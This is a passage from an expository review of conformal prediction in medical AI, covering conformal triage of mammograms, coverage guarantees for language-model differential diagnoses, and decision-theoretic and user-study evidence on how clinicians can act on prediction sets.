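disease rate among cleared = prevalence × share of diseased patients cleared / share of all patients cleared

Conformal triage and conformal selection limit the disease rate among cleared patients, while separate thresholds for each diagnosis limit the share of diseased patients who are cleared. When a disease is rare, the first limit is easy to meet and protects very few of the people who have the disease.

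Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, provide realistic numbers, although their method isn't conformal. They applied an existing risk model to 114,229 screening mammograms, 864 of which came from women who had breast cancer within a year, and simulated two thresholds for clearing mammograms unread:

| Rule | Mammograms cleared | Cancer rate among cleared | Share of all cancers cleared |
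|---|---|---|---|
| Clear everyone | 100% | 0.76% | 100% |
| Risk score up to 0.20 | 74.6% | 0.26% | 25.8% |
| Risk score up to 0.05 | 36.0% | 0.12% | 5.7% |

A guarantee that at most 1% of cleared women have cancer is weak here, because a hospital could meet it by clearing everyone without a model. Conformal selection with *q* = 1% could also clear everyone. At the 0.20 threshold, 99.7% of the cleared mammograms are free of cancer, but they include 223 of the 864 cancers.

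Radiologists had missed 82 of those 223 cancers in ordinary practice, so clearing the mammograms would have lost the 141 that they had found. Bernstein and colleagues then suppose that radiologists with fewer mammograms to read would catch 30% of the cancers they had missed in the remaining mammograms, a figure chosen only as an illustration. The net loss would then be 121 cancers at the 0.20 threshold and none at the 0.05 threshold.

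It is therefore better to report both rates, as Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) do in *TRUST*. During training, their method repeatedly recalculates a clearing threshold and penalizes the model when a cancer scores near or below it. They then chose a final threshold to keep at least 98% of cancers for review and tested it on 4,797 screening cases from Newfoundland and Labrador, including 119 cancers. The rule cleared 19.74% of the cases. With 99% confidence, at most 0.70% of cases cleared this way have cancer.

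These figures imply that the rule cleared one cancer among about 947 cases. The same binomial calculation for the 119 cancers gives an upper limit of 5.4% on the share of cancers cleared, so the data don't establish the 98% target with that confidence. About 2.5% of the test cases were cancers, so a limit of 0.70% among cleared cases is informative. It would mean little in a population like Bernstein and colleagues', where the cancer rate is 0.76% before any clearing.

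A change in prevalence can break the guarantee among cleared patients, but the guarantee among diseased patients still holds as long as the disease looks the same. The second guarantee is harder to obtain because it needs diseased patients for calibration. To be 95% confident that the disease rate among cleared patients is at most 1%, a hospital needs 299 cleared cases, all free of disease. To be equally confident that its rule clears at most 1% of cancers, it needs 299 cancers, none of which the rule clears. Finding that many cancers would take about 39,500 mammograms at the cancer rate in Bernstein and colleagues' data.

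## Can a medical language model give a differential diagnosis with guaranteed coverage?

A language model, a program trained to continue text, can write a differential diagnosis in free text, but conformal prediction as described so far needs a fixed list of labels to score. The usual method works when someone supplies the options, as in an exam. When the model must generate the diagnoses itself, coverage can't exceed the share of patients for whom it generates the right one. The guarantee also depends on how someone decides whether an answer is right.

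### Exam questions with fixed options

A medical exam question with four options is a classification task with four labels. The software reads the probability the model gives each option letter, and calibration works as it does for images. Ke, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness Coverage Evaluation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, tested a conformal method with four models on three collections of questions. They report that error rates stayed within the chosen limits and that the prediction sets shrank as those limits were raised.

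Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, adapted the method so that it doesn't need the model's probabilities. They asked each model every question 20 times, shuffling the options each time, and built the sets from how often it chose each one. For questions about diagnosis, with a 90% target, three of their models gave these results:

| Model | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, general-purpose | 85.2% | 1.09 |
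| OpenBioLLM-70B, trained further on medical text | 89.7% | 1.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B, trained to reason before answering | 95.3% | 1.19 |

If none of Llama's sets was empty, at most 9% of them held more than one option, so they were mostly single answers. Llama's coverage may have fallen short because the target applied to all question types together. These are older models, and newer ones should do better on the same questions.

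Exam questions also contain all the information needed to answer them, while a patient's first account of their symptoms is often incomplete. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) had a language model remove key details from questions in two exam collections. Human annotators typically rated the missing details as essential, but removing them changed the size of the prediction sets much less than adding an option to abstain did. An extra option gives the sets more room to grow, which may explain part of the difference. Annotators thought abstaining was right for 78% of the incomplete questions they judged, but the model being tested abstained in only 13% of those cases. A short list is therefore weak evidence that the model has enough information about the patient.

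### Calling in more agents when the set is long

*ConfAgents* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses set size to decide how much computation to use on a case. Its agents are language models, each given a role and a task. A main agent gives each option a probability, and the software builds a LAC set with one threshold. If the set holds one option, the system returns it as the answer. If it holds more, the main agent recruits a specialist agent for each relevant field, such as cardiology. The specialists break the case into smaller questions, search a medical manual for evidence and write reports. The main agent then chooses a final answer.

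| Exam and model | Main model alone | ConfAgents | Most accurate rival team of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, DeepSeek-V3 | 65.7% in 7 s | 75.7% in 66 s | 71.4% in 141 s |
| MMLU, DeepSeek-V3 | 76.5% in 4 s | 80.0% in 49 s | 84.4% in 113 s |
| MedQA, GPT-4o | 56.8% in 1 s | 80.2% in 9 s | 79.9% in 57 s |

The time saving is clear, but the accuracy gains over other agent teams are uncertain because each test subset had only 100 questions. With no other agents, a few worked examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MedQA to 72.4%, and answering took about a second.

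ConfAgents doesn't keep the conformal guarantee. For each new case, it picks the most similar questions in its knowledge base as the calibration set, but the standard proof requires a calibration set chosen without regard to the new case. Even valid prediction sets would not limit the error rate among the single-diagnosis sets that the system accepts, for the same reasons that they don't limit it among patients cleared with the set {negative}. The system also outputs only one diagnosis, so clinicians never see the alternatives.

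### Sampling a list of free-text answers

Without options to score, software can ask the model for answers until it has a good enough list. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, introduced a method that does this in three steps:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Drop it if its estimated quality is too low or if it is too similar to an answer already on the list. Otherwise, add it.
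3. Stop if the estimated confidence in the whole list is high enough or the sampling budget is used up. Otherwise, return to step 1.

The method has thresholds for quality, similarity and confidence. To choose them, it tries many combinations on calibration cases and counts how often the final list contains no acceptable answer. It then tests whether each combination's true miss rate could be above the limit. With 100 calibration cases, a 10% limit and 95% confidence, a single combination passes if it misses at most four cases. Among the combinations that pass, the method selects one that keeps lists short and wastes few samples. If none passes, it returns no thresholds.

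The guarantee is that, with 95% probability over the calibration cases, the list will hold at least one acceptable answer for at least 90% of future cases. Quach and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions, news summaries and chest X-ray reports written by a model that is very small by current standards. Average miss rates stayed within every limit that the method could reach.

### The ceiling on coverage

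Some coverage targets can't be met because filtering can only remove answers the model has sampled. If the right diagnosis appears among the samples for 85% of patients, a list of every sample has 85% coverage, and no filtering threshold can raise it to 90%.

Quach and colleagues use a simplified calculation to show when more samples would help. If each sample had an independent 30% chance of being right, seven samples would be enough for 90% coverage, because the chance that all seven are wrong is 0.7 to the seventh power, or about 0.08. But the chance of a correct sample differs from patient to patient, and when the model almost never generates the correct disease, drawing more samples does little to help.

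Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, estimate the highest achievable coverage before setting a target. They count the calibration cases in which none of the model's sampled answers is correct. If this happens for 15 of 99 patients, their formula gives a lowest possible miscoverage rate of 15/100. They calibrate with conformal risk control, which requires a slightly higher rate, (15 + 1)/100, so the highest coverage target they can meet is 84%. With the roughly 2,000 calibration questions they used for each dataset, the difference between the two rates is negligible.

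They tested this on six question sets, including two medical exams converted to free-text questions, and took 20 samples per question. Coverage generally met targets below the ceiling and missed targets above it. Taking more samples raised the ceiling, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, shows how low the ceiling can be on general-knowledge questions. The study took 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and aimed for 90% coverage. One model, Qwen3-8B, gave these results on four of the six collections:

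| Questions | Right answer among the samples | Coverage | Average number of answers listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigInst | 100% | 93.5% | 1.0 |
| TriviaQA | 81.1% | 81.1% | 1.8 |
| PopQA | 53.3% | 53.3% | 1.7 |
| SimpleQA | 36.7% | 36.7% | 1.8 |

Coverage missed the target in 16 of the 18 combinations of three models and six collections, and in 15 of those 16 it equalled the ceiling exactly. The lists stayed short even where coverage was worst, because the model kept repeating the same few wrong answers. A clinician who took a short list as a sign of confidence would be misled. The larger Qwen3-32B had the right answer among its samples for 66.0% of questions, compared with 61.1% for Qwen3-8B.

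One remedy is to warn the reader when the right answer is probably missing. In tests on 29 combinations of models and questions, Azizi's detector put a warning on 46% of lists. On average, 92% of lists then either contained the right answer or had a correct warning that it was missing. But only 57% of the warnings were correct, so a clinician might soon ignore them.

A hospital can avoid the ceiling by supplying its own list of diagnoses and having the model score each one. Every diagnosis on the list can then enter the set, and ordinary conformal prediction applies again. However, the sets may be long, and they will still miss a patient's disease if it is not on the list.

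### Who decides that an answer is right?

To calibrate on free text, someone has to decide whether "heart attack" matches a recorded diagnosis of "myocardial infarction", and whether the broader "acute coronary syndrome" does too. Accepting broad answers makes coverage easier to reach, but those answers tell the clinician less. A hospital with thousands of sampled answers will probably leave these decisions to software, and the coverage guarantee then applies to answers the software marks as matches.

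Li and colleagues count an answer as correct if another model rates it as similar enough to the reference answer. That rating could be too high for "hyperthyroidism" when the patient has hypothyroidism, the opposite condition with a nearly identical name. Quach and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if the check is too strict, as long as every answer it accepts is truly acceptable, though the lists may be longer than necessary. Their proof does not cover a check that accepts wrong answers.

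*A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, November 2026) tested this directly with radiologists. A medical language model wrote ten reports for each of 97 chest X-ray exams, and two radiologists compared the reports with the images in 12 categories, such as pneumonia and the outline of the heart. A report was acceptable if it was correct in every category that mattered for the patient, and 39.4% of the reports were acceptable.

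The researchers then scored the same reports with 14 automatic measures. Conformal studies, including that of Quach and colleagues, often use CheXbert, software that extracts findings from a report and compares them with those in the original. Its scores were not positively correlated with the radiologists' verdicts (−0.13, where 1 would be perfect agreement on the ranking). The best measure, GREEN, which checks for clinically significant errors, reached 0.70. Scoring with CheXbert assumes that the original report is correct, but the radiologists also found 30 of the 97 original reports unacceptable.

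When CheXbert supplied the labels for calibration and the target was 70%, Quach and colleagues' method covered 75% to 76% of exams by the radiologists' standard, but its sets contained an average of 9.6 to 9.9 of the ten reports. A newer method, SCOPE-Gen, returned about five reports and covered 67% to 68% of exams. At a lower target, one version of the older method returned all ten reports for every exam and covered 77%. That is the highest coverage possible with these reports, so a 90% target was impossible whichever software judged them.

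Calibrating on the radiologists' verdicts did not make the sets useful. Quach and colleagues' method found usable thresholds in only 3 to 6 of 100 random splits. One version of SCOPE-Gen always found them and reached 73% coverage, but its sets contained 8.6 of the ten reports on average, more than most radiologists would choose to read to find an acceptable one. These figures are rough because calibration used only 77 exams.

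### Removing statements instead of adding diagnoses

Another family of methods starts with one answer and deletes the claims the model can't support. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) introduced this approach. The software splits the answer into separate claims and gives each a confidence score. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) explains that the method represents each calibration answer by the highest score among its false claims. The usual formula turns these scores into a threshold for a 90% target. The software deletes every claim in a new answer that doesn't score above the threshold, and all the remaining claims are true with 90% probability.

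This guarantee is nearly the reverse of coverage. Suppose a model writes that a patient has a fever, a raised white cell count and either pneumonia or a pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lung). If the software deletes the embolism because its score is low, the remaining text can be entirely true while omitting the patient's actual diagnosis. An empty text also satisfies the guarantee. A differential diagnosis lists several conditions, of which usually only one is present, so a filter that keeps only true diagnoses would have to delete most of the list.

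Quach and colleagues promise both a list with at least one acceptable report and a selection of sentences from it that are all correct. These promises depend heavily on how correctness is judged. They counted a sentence from an X-ray report as correct if a measure of its word overlap with some sentence in the original report was at least 0.4. By that measure, the contradictory sentences "There is no pneumothorax" and "There is a pneumothorax" score 0.75, because three of the four words match in order.

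Extracting facts from an existing document is an easier use for this kind of filter, since each fact can be checked against the document. In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, Shrestha and Kim (2026) had GPT-4.1 extract drug names, conditions and side effects from 1,000 US drug labels. They also had GPT-4.1 and Llama-4-Maverick extract findings from 100 chest X-ray reports. The software accepted an item if the model's confidence was above a threshold and sent the rest to a person. Up to 5% of the accepted items were allowed to be wrong for the drug labels, and up to 10% for the X-ray reports.

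| Source | Type of item | Model | Confidence needed | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug labels | Adverse reactions | GPT-4.1 | 0.479 | 0% |
| | Drug interactions | GPT-4.1 | above 0.999 | 59.8% |
| | Use in children | GPT-4.1 | no level was enough | 100% |
| X-ray reports | Findings present | GPT-4.1 | 0.998 | 52.1% |
| | Findings present | Llama-4-Maverick | 0.500 | 0.2% |
| | Uncertain findings | both | no level was enough | 100% |

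GPT-4.1 was right more often than its confidence implied on most sections of the drug labels, but both models were right less often than their confidence implied on the X-ray reports. Shrestha and Kim attribute this to the documents, since drug labels follow a set structure. But the grading also differed. Another language model checked the drug-label items, while an X-ray item had to match a physician's annotation exactly, which would make the models look worse on the X-ray reports.

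With one threshold for all types of finding, about 12% of GPT-4.1's accepted X-ray items and 13% of Llama's were wrong, slightly above the 10% limit. The threshold was the lowest one that met the limit on the calibration items, with no margin for random variation, so small overshoots are expected.

### Moving from exams to patients

Many commercial models don't provide the probabilities behind their answers. Machcha and colleagues had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models out of their study for this reason. Repeated sampling can estimate the probabilities, but it takes 20 or 50 runs per patient, and with 20 samples the estimates can only move in steps of 5%. An answer that appears in all 20 samples also gets the same estimated probability whether it is right or wrong.

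A threshold calibrated on exam questions does not guarantee coverage for patients, because exam cases and patients are not exchangeable. Exam writers choose instructive cases and include the decisive clue, while clinicians see common complaints, incomplete histories and people with two diseases. Public exam questions may also have been in the model's training data. The model would then do better on them than on new cases, making the threshold too strict and leaving true diagnoses off the lists. Kontogeorgis and colleagues guarded against this by using only X-ray exams that their model's developers had set aside for testing. A hospital needs to calibrate the threshold on its own recent cases with confirmed diagnoses, just as it does for an image classifier.

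It also needs new thresholds whenever the model changes. GPT-4.1 and Llama-4-Maverick were about equally accurate at extracting findings from X-ray reports, yet one needed a confidence threshold of 0.998 for findings that were present and the other needed 0.500. If a vendor replaced the model with the higher threshold with the other one and kept the old threshold, the software would probably send many correct findings to a person. The opposite replacement would let too many errors through. Changing the model's instructions or sampling settings can have the same effect, so a hospital should settle on the model, instructions and settings before it calibrates, and recalibrate after any update.

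### Conversations in which the facts arrive in turns

Quach and colleagues exclude conversations from their guarantee, because each prompt depends on the ones before it. In *DoC*, Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026) trained a small model to follow a conversation between clinicians and a patient and decide at each stage whether to name a diagnosis or wait. Its first diagnosis was right 76.7% of the time in 60 transcribed simulations of emergency calls and 51.2% of the time in 69 history-taking conversations. DoC isn't conformal and has no guarantee, but it shows that a conformal method would have to handle a model that can name a diagnosis too early and can change it later.

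If an assistant updates its list of diagnoses ten times during a conversation, with 90% coverage at each update, the misses could fall on different patients each time. In the worst case, every patient would get at least one list without the true diagnosis. Coverage can also fall below 90% if the clinician stops as soon as the list shrinks to one diagnosis, because that rule selects lists for which the model's confidence is highest, whether or not the diagnosis is correct.

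A hospital could prevent this by treating each calibration conversation as one case and recording the worst score that the true diagnosis receives at any update. If it calibrates on those worst scores, the true diagnosis stays on every list for 90% of patients, whenever the clinician stops. The lists would probably be long, because the worst score usually comes early, before the patient has mentioned the symptom that points to the diagnosis. Starting the lists only after the opening questions would shorten them. Ge and colleagues similarly penalize their model for naming a diagnosis during the opening exchanges. If the assistant also asks questions, those questions change what the patient reveals, so the calibration conversations have to include the same assistant.

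## How should a clinician act on a set?

A dermatologist who sees the set {nevus, melanoma} still has to decide whether to take a biopsy. That decision depends on the probability of melanoma, which the set doesn't give, and on how much harm a missed melanoma or an unnecessary biopsy would do. Decision theory combines the probability with the harms, and Hullman and colleagues use it to compare what a clinician can do with a set and with a calibrated probability.

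### Losses and the value of information

Their framework starts from an unknown state (the patient's diagnosis), a choice of actions and a loss for each combination of action and state. Before choosing, the clinician sees a signal, such as a probability or a prediction set. Suppose a missed melanoma costs 100 and a needless biopsy costs 1:

| Action | Benign lesion | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | 1 | 0 |
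| No biopsy | 0 | 100 |

If the probability of melanoma is *p*, the expected loss is 1 − p with a biopsy and 100p without one. The two are equal at p = 1/101, or about 1%, so a clinician who wants the lowest average loss should take a biopsy above 1% and skip it below. At 0.5%, the expected loss is 0.995 with a biopsy and 0.5 without. Skipping the biopsy then isn't a bad decision, even though one in 200 such patients will have melanoma. Hullman and colleagues argue that judging a decision fairly means considering what the clinician could know at the time.

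The value of a signal is how much it lowers the expected loss of someone who uses it optimally. Suppose 2% of a clinic's patients have melanoma. With no other information, the best policy is to biopsy everyone, at an average loss of 0.98. Suppose a calibrated model then gives 80% of the patients a melanoma probability of 0.5% and the other 20% a probability of 8%. The clinic can skip the biopsy for the first group, which lowers the average loss to 0.58, so the probabilities are worth 0.40 per patient. If every patient instead gets the set {nevus, melanoma}, the sets have no value for this decision, whatever their coverage.

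### Four ways to read the same set

Hullman and colleagues formalize several possible strategies for using a set. One is to form a diagnosis first and then check whether it is on the list. In their version, the clinician starts from the prevalence of each diagnosis, then assigns 90% of the probability to the listed diagnoses and 10% to the rest, dividing each share in proportion to prevalence. If the set lists nevus, which 60% of patients have, and melanoma, which 2% have, melanoma gets 0.90 × 2/62, or 2.9%. A clinician who does this misreads the 90% as the probability that this particular set contains the correct diagnosis.

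Another strategy is to consider only the listed diagnoses. This can make sense when there are hundreds of candidates and little time, because a short list lets the clinician examine a few possibilities closely. However, the clinician may miss a diagnosis that isn't on the list. A cruder version treats all the listed diagnoses as equally likely, which gives melanoma a probability of 50%.

A cautious clinician can instead choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss over the list. For {nevus, melanoma}, the worst loss is 1 with a biopsy and 100 without one.

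| Strategy | Probability of melanoma | Biopsy? |
|---|---|---|
| Check against prevalence | 2.9% | yes |
| Treat listed diagnoses as equally likely | 50% | yes |
| Guard against the worst listed diagnosis | not used | yes |
| Use the patient's calibrated probability | 0.5% | no |

A clinician who has only the set would use it best by looking up how many past patients with exactly that set had melanoma. This works when there are few possible sets. Four diagnoses allow 16 sets, but 20 diagnoses allow more than a million, and most of those would have no past patients.

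### Ruling conditions in and out

Lu and colleagues interviewed four clinicians and identified two uses that depend on whether the set includes particular conditions. The first is ruling out a danger before treatment. Doctors usually treat a stroke caused by a clot with a clot-breaking drug, but the drug worsens a bleeding stroke, so they order a CT scan first. With a prediction set, they could withhold the drug whenever the set includes haemorrhage.

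For this use, haemorrhage needs its own threshold and a strict target. But if the target is so strict that haemorrhage appears on nearly every list, doctors following the rule will also withhold the drug from people who need it, so they have to weigh that harm as well.

The second use is ruling in critical conditions in an emergency department, where staff want to keep seriously ill patients and send the others home. One clinician described how a doctor with 20 patients might discharge three after a quick look, without waiting for the radiologist, because the software rated an abnormality as very unlikely. Lu and colleagues think sets suit this task because there are many critical conditions and some are more worrying in combination. But a listed condition is a reason to keep examining the patient, not a diagnosis. To send the other patients home, staff need a separate limit on how many of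 them are ill.

### When is the worst case the right guide?

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) proves that worst-case reasoning is the best policy for one kind of cautious decision maker. This person wants a level of utility (the opposite of loss) that outcomes will reach for at least 1 − α of patients, and wants that level to be as high as possible on average. In finance, such a level is called the value at risk.

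The proof assumes that the clinician knows nothing about the diagnosis beyond the set, that the sets have marginal coverage of at least 1 − α, and that α is below 0.5. Many patient populations fit these assumptions, and worst-case reasoning gives the best result in the least favourable one. Kiyani and colleagues also prove that a set can contain all the information such a clinician needs, but only if its design takes the utilities into account.

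*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) gives a version for a single patient. The value at risk equals the best worst-case utility over any set that contains the diagnosis with probability at least 1 − α. If nevus and melanoma are the only possible diagnoses, and a clinician with α = 0.10 knows that the probability of melanoma is 0.5%, then {nevus} is such a set, and the worst case over it favours no biopsy. The larger set {nevus, melanoma} leads a clinician to biopsy only because they don't know that probability.

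The answer would be the same at a melanoma probability of 9%. Skipping the biopsy causes no loss for 91% of such patients, which meets the 90% goal, even though the expected loss is 9. The value at risk does not depend on how bad an outcome is when that outcome's probability is below α, so it suits a dangerous disease only if α is very small.

Kiyani and colleagues tested their method on chest X-rays labelled normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 or lung opacity. The possible actions were no action, antibiotics, quarantine and further tests. Using calibrated probabilities to choose the action with the highest expected utility gave the best average utility, but it meant no action for over 60% of the COVID-19 patients. With α = 0.02, their method reduced that share to under 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%.

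This comparison depends heavily on their table of utilities, which they constructed with AI assistance. In the table, further tests score 6 points lower than no action for a healthy patient and 8 points higher for a patient with COVID-19. If those were the only two possibilities, maximizing expected utility would mean ordering no further tests until the probability of COVID-19 reached 43%. Few doctors would wait that long, so the missed cases may be due more to the table than to using probabilities. With the same table, worst-case reasoning amounts to treating a single listed diagnosis and ordering further tests whenever the list is longer.

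### The danger outside the list

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, object that worst-case reasoning ignores the diagnoses left off the list. They assume that each patient's set has at least a 1 − α chance of containing the diagnosis, and derive the largest expected loss an action could have:

worst loss inside + α × max(0, worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

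If the set is {nevus}, then by this formula skipping the biopsy could have an expected loss of 100α, which is 10 at 90% coverage, compared with 1 for the biopsy. Skipping it is therefore justified only if α is below 1%. Ordinary worst-case reasoning favours skipping it because a nevus needs no biopsy.

Wang and Dobriban compared their method with Kiyani and colleagues' on the same X-ray collection. The two performed similarly with the original losses. When the loss for severe mistakes was multiplied by ten, Kiyani and colleagues' method did much worse as α grew, while Wang and Dobriban's stayed stable and almost eliminated the worst decisions for patients with critical conditions. Its average loss was close to that of acting on calibrated probabilities.

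Because no method can guarantee the per-patient coverage that the formula needs, Wang and Dobriban use sets with marginal coverage instead. If 60% of patients get the set {nevus} at 99% marginal coverage, up to 1.7% of those patients could have melanoma, which is above the 1% risk at which a biopsy becomes worthwhile.

Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, point out that a policy can also be safe on average but unsafe for patients who receive a particular treatment, such as surgery. Their method sets a threshold for each action, so that coverage reaches the target among the patients assigned that action. On the chest X-rays, with a 95% target, it was the only method tested that achieved this for every action. However, its sets averaged 3.37 of the four possible labels, compared with 3.25 for the earlier method. Such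 large sets may help software choose an action, but they give a reader very little information.

When the treatment changes the outcome, a clinician also needs to know how the patient would do on each drug, which a list of diagnoses doesn't show. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) therefore uses a separate set of likely outcomes for each action and compares the worst outcome in each set.

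### When the clinician knows something the model does not

A melanoma probability of 0.5% describes patients with similar images. Suppose this patient says the mole has doubled in size in two months. If such growth is ten times as common with melanoma as with a benign lesion among patients with similar images, the odds of melanoma rise from 1:199 to 10:199. The probability is now 4.8%, and the patient should have a biopsy.

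A clinician who relied only on the model's 0.5% probability of melanoma would skip further testing. Hullman and colleagues point out that a probability calibrated on images may not be right for a clinician who has also taken the patient's history. The potential harm is greatest when nearly all the useful information is in the history rather than the image. A set may then be more helpful, since {nevus, melanoma} keeps melanoma under consideration and lets the clinician weigh the two diagnoses. But sets have a similar limitation, because coverage across all patients may not hold among those with fast-growing moles.

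A probability is more useful than a prediction set when the clinician has nothing to add or can estimate how much a new fact should change the probability. Studies comparing people with statistical models given the same information have tended to find that the models decide better on average. According to Hullman and colleagues, the ideal signal would be a probability calibrated to both the model's assessment and the clinician's. Building one would require records of what clinicians thought before they saw the model's output.

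Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, combine the two assessments in one set. The clinician first proposes a list, and the program then removes some diagnoses and adds others under two limits:

- If the clinician's list contains the true diagnosis, the program may drop it in at most a share ε of cases.
- If the clinician's list misses the true diagnosis, the program must add it in at least a share 1 − δ of cases.

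The program uses one threshold for diagnoses the clinician listed and another for the rest. To calibrate them, it sorts past patients by whether the clinician's list contained the true diagnosis and applies the usual formula within each group. Noorani and colleagues tested this on synthetic patient records, with the two likeliest diagnoses from each record's own differential standing in for a clinician's list:

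| List | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated clinician | 87% | 1.95 |
| GPT-5 alone | 93% | 1.95 |
| Clinician and GPT-5 | 93% | 1.65 |
| GPT-4o alone | 90% | 9.12 |
| Clinician and GPT-4o | 93% | 3.14 |

The combined lists are clearly better than either source alone, but no real clinician took part, and the simulated one had no information that the program lacked. The limits were also loose, since δ = 0.45 allowed the program to leave out the true diagnosis in up to 45% of the cases the clinician had missed. A stricter limit needs more of those cases for calibration, and a clinician with 87% coverage misses only about 13 per 100 patients. The program may also remove a diagnosis that the clinician listed for a good reason, based on information the program lacks, and ε limits this only on average.

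Clinicians may change how they write their lists after working with the program, so Noorani and colleagues also offer a version that updates the thresholds after each patient. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) extends the approach to repeated exchanges about the same case and lets the user define what counts as harm and what counts as a useful addition.

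### Showing probabilities and choosing α

If the predicted probabilities are calibrated and the clinician has no other information, adding a prediction set doesn't improve a decision such as whether to biopsy. If the probabilities are poorly calibrated, showing them beside the set may mislead the clinician. Showing both is reasonable when the hospital has checked the probabilities for that kind of decision.

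According to *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025), that check needs only *m* tests for a decision with *m* actions, which can be simpler than calibrating every probability. For a biopsy decision, the hospital would check that predicted and observed melanoma rates agree among patients above the 1% cutoff and among those below it. A clinician who wants the lowest expected loss can then act on the probabilities as if they were correct.

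Yaseen, Hippe and colleagues (2026), in *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, built a prototype that predicts whether a patient's advanced lung cancer will respond to treatment. When the prediction set contains both outcomes, the prototype recommends closer monitoring or more tests instead of a change of treatment. They haven't tested it with clinicians, and the underlying study had only 27 patients with a known response.

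They chose α = 0.20 because a stricter target would have left too many patients with both outcomes in the set. The best model based on pre-treatment data gave 24 of the 27 patients a single outcome, but that outcome was wrong for six of them (25%).

It is safer to choose α based on the consequences of the decision. Hullman and colleagues suggest reversing the usual order by first setting a minimum standard for decisions and then seeking the highest coverage that meets it. A clinic could try several values of α on past cases, apply its intended rule to the resulting sets and add up the losses. It would then compute the final threshold on cases not used to choose α, to keep the coverage guarantee. Because losses differ between decisions, a clinic that uses the same program to order biopsies and to choose treatments may need a different α for each.

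## Do people decide better with a set than with one label and a confidence?

Experiments are needed to show how people actually use prediction sets, since decision theory covers only how a clinician should use them. One large experiment has directly compared the two formats, giving one group prediction sets and another the same model's top label with its probability. The participants were members of the public labelling everyday photographs. Those given sets did slightly better overall. Sets tended to help when the model's top label was wrong and to hinder when it was right. Other experiments compared sets with a label without a probability, with lists of fixed length, or with a rule that people must choose from the set.

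No published trial appears to have randomly assigned practising clinicians to use conformal sets. Hullman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was still unclear how sets affect decisions compared with other displays.

### A set against a single label

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) recruited 600 adults online and analysed the answers of 599. Each person chose one of 1,000 labels for each of 16 photographs and earned 25 cents for each correct answer. One group had no help. The other three groups saw either the model's top label with its softmax probability, its ten most probable labels with their softmax probabilities, or a RAPS set with a 95% coverage target. The sets listed labels in order of probability but didn't show the probabilities.

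The model's top label was right for 82.5% of ordinary photographs. To test unfamiliar images, the researchers added severe blur, snow or frost to 12 of the 16 photographs each person saw. They also made half of the photographs "hard", meaning the model gave the true label a low probability.

Overall, people labelled 41% of the photographs correctly without help, 63% with the top label, 64% with ten labels and 66% with sets. The small differences between displays conceal large ones between types of photograph:

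| Photographs | Average set size | Top label | Ten labels | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 8.0 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Altered, easy | 5.0 to 28.1 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Altered, hard, shorter sets | 30.1 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Altered, hard, longer sets | 90.8 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Sets did best on the hard photographs, mostly because they contained the right answer more often. In the third row, the top label was wrong for all ten photographs, while the set included the right label for nine. People who saw the wrong top label did worse than people without help, who got 23.6% right. But on the photographs with the longest sets, people without help got 52.2% right and did as well as people with sets.

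On the easy altered photographs, every display included the right label, but people with sets still did worst. They had more wrong labels to read than people with a single label, and they did not see a probability showing that the first label was almost certain. The experiment can't separate these two causes because no group saw sets with probabilities.

The overall result therefore depends on the mix of easy and hard photographs. Among the altered photographs, sets lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points on easy ones and raised it by about 19 on hard ones. If those differences held elsewhere, sets would lead to higher accuracy than a single label with a probability only where more than about a third of the images were hard, compared with half in the experiment.

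In a smaller, earlier study, people got 76% right whether they saw RAPS sets or the top label alone. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, recruited 120 people online for their experiments, 30 of them for this comparison. Everyone labelled the same 18 small photographs, choosing from 100 possible labels, and the sets had a 90% coverage target.

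The researchers had picked the photographs by hand. For six of them, the top label was wrong but the set included the right one, and for the rest both displays included the right label. The sets therefore included the right label more often than the top label alone did, but they did not raise accuracy. But with only 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of several points. It also showed the top label without a confidence, but introduced each set with the words "The classifier is 90% sure that the true answer is in". This wording gave one group information that the other lacked, and it misstates what the guarantee means.

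People given sets rated their trust in the model at 8.0 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for people given the top label, and found the predictions more useful. On the easiest photographs they were more confident in their answers but no more accurate. Only the ratings improved in this comparison, although the paper's abstract suggests that sets improve the performance of people and model together.

Babbar and colleagues also tested a variant that leaves some cases entirely to the person. The program learns which cases a person is likely to handle better and computes the threshold from the remaining calibration cases. With a simulated expert, handing over about 20% of the images reduced the average RAPS set from 3.75 labels to 2.36 for the remaining images.

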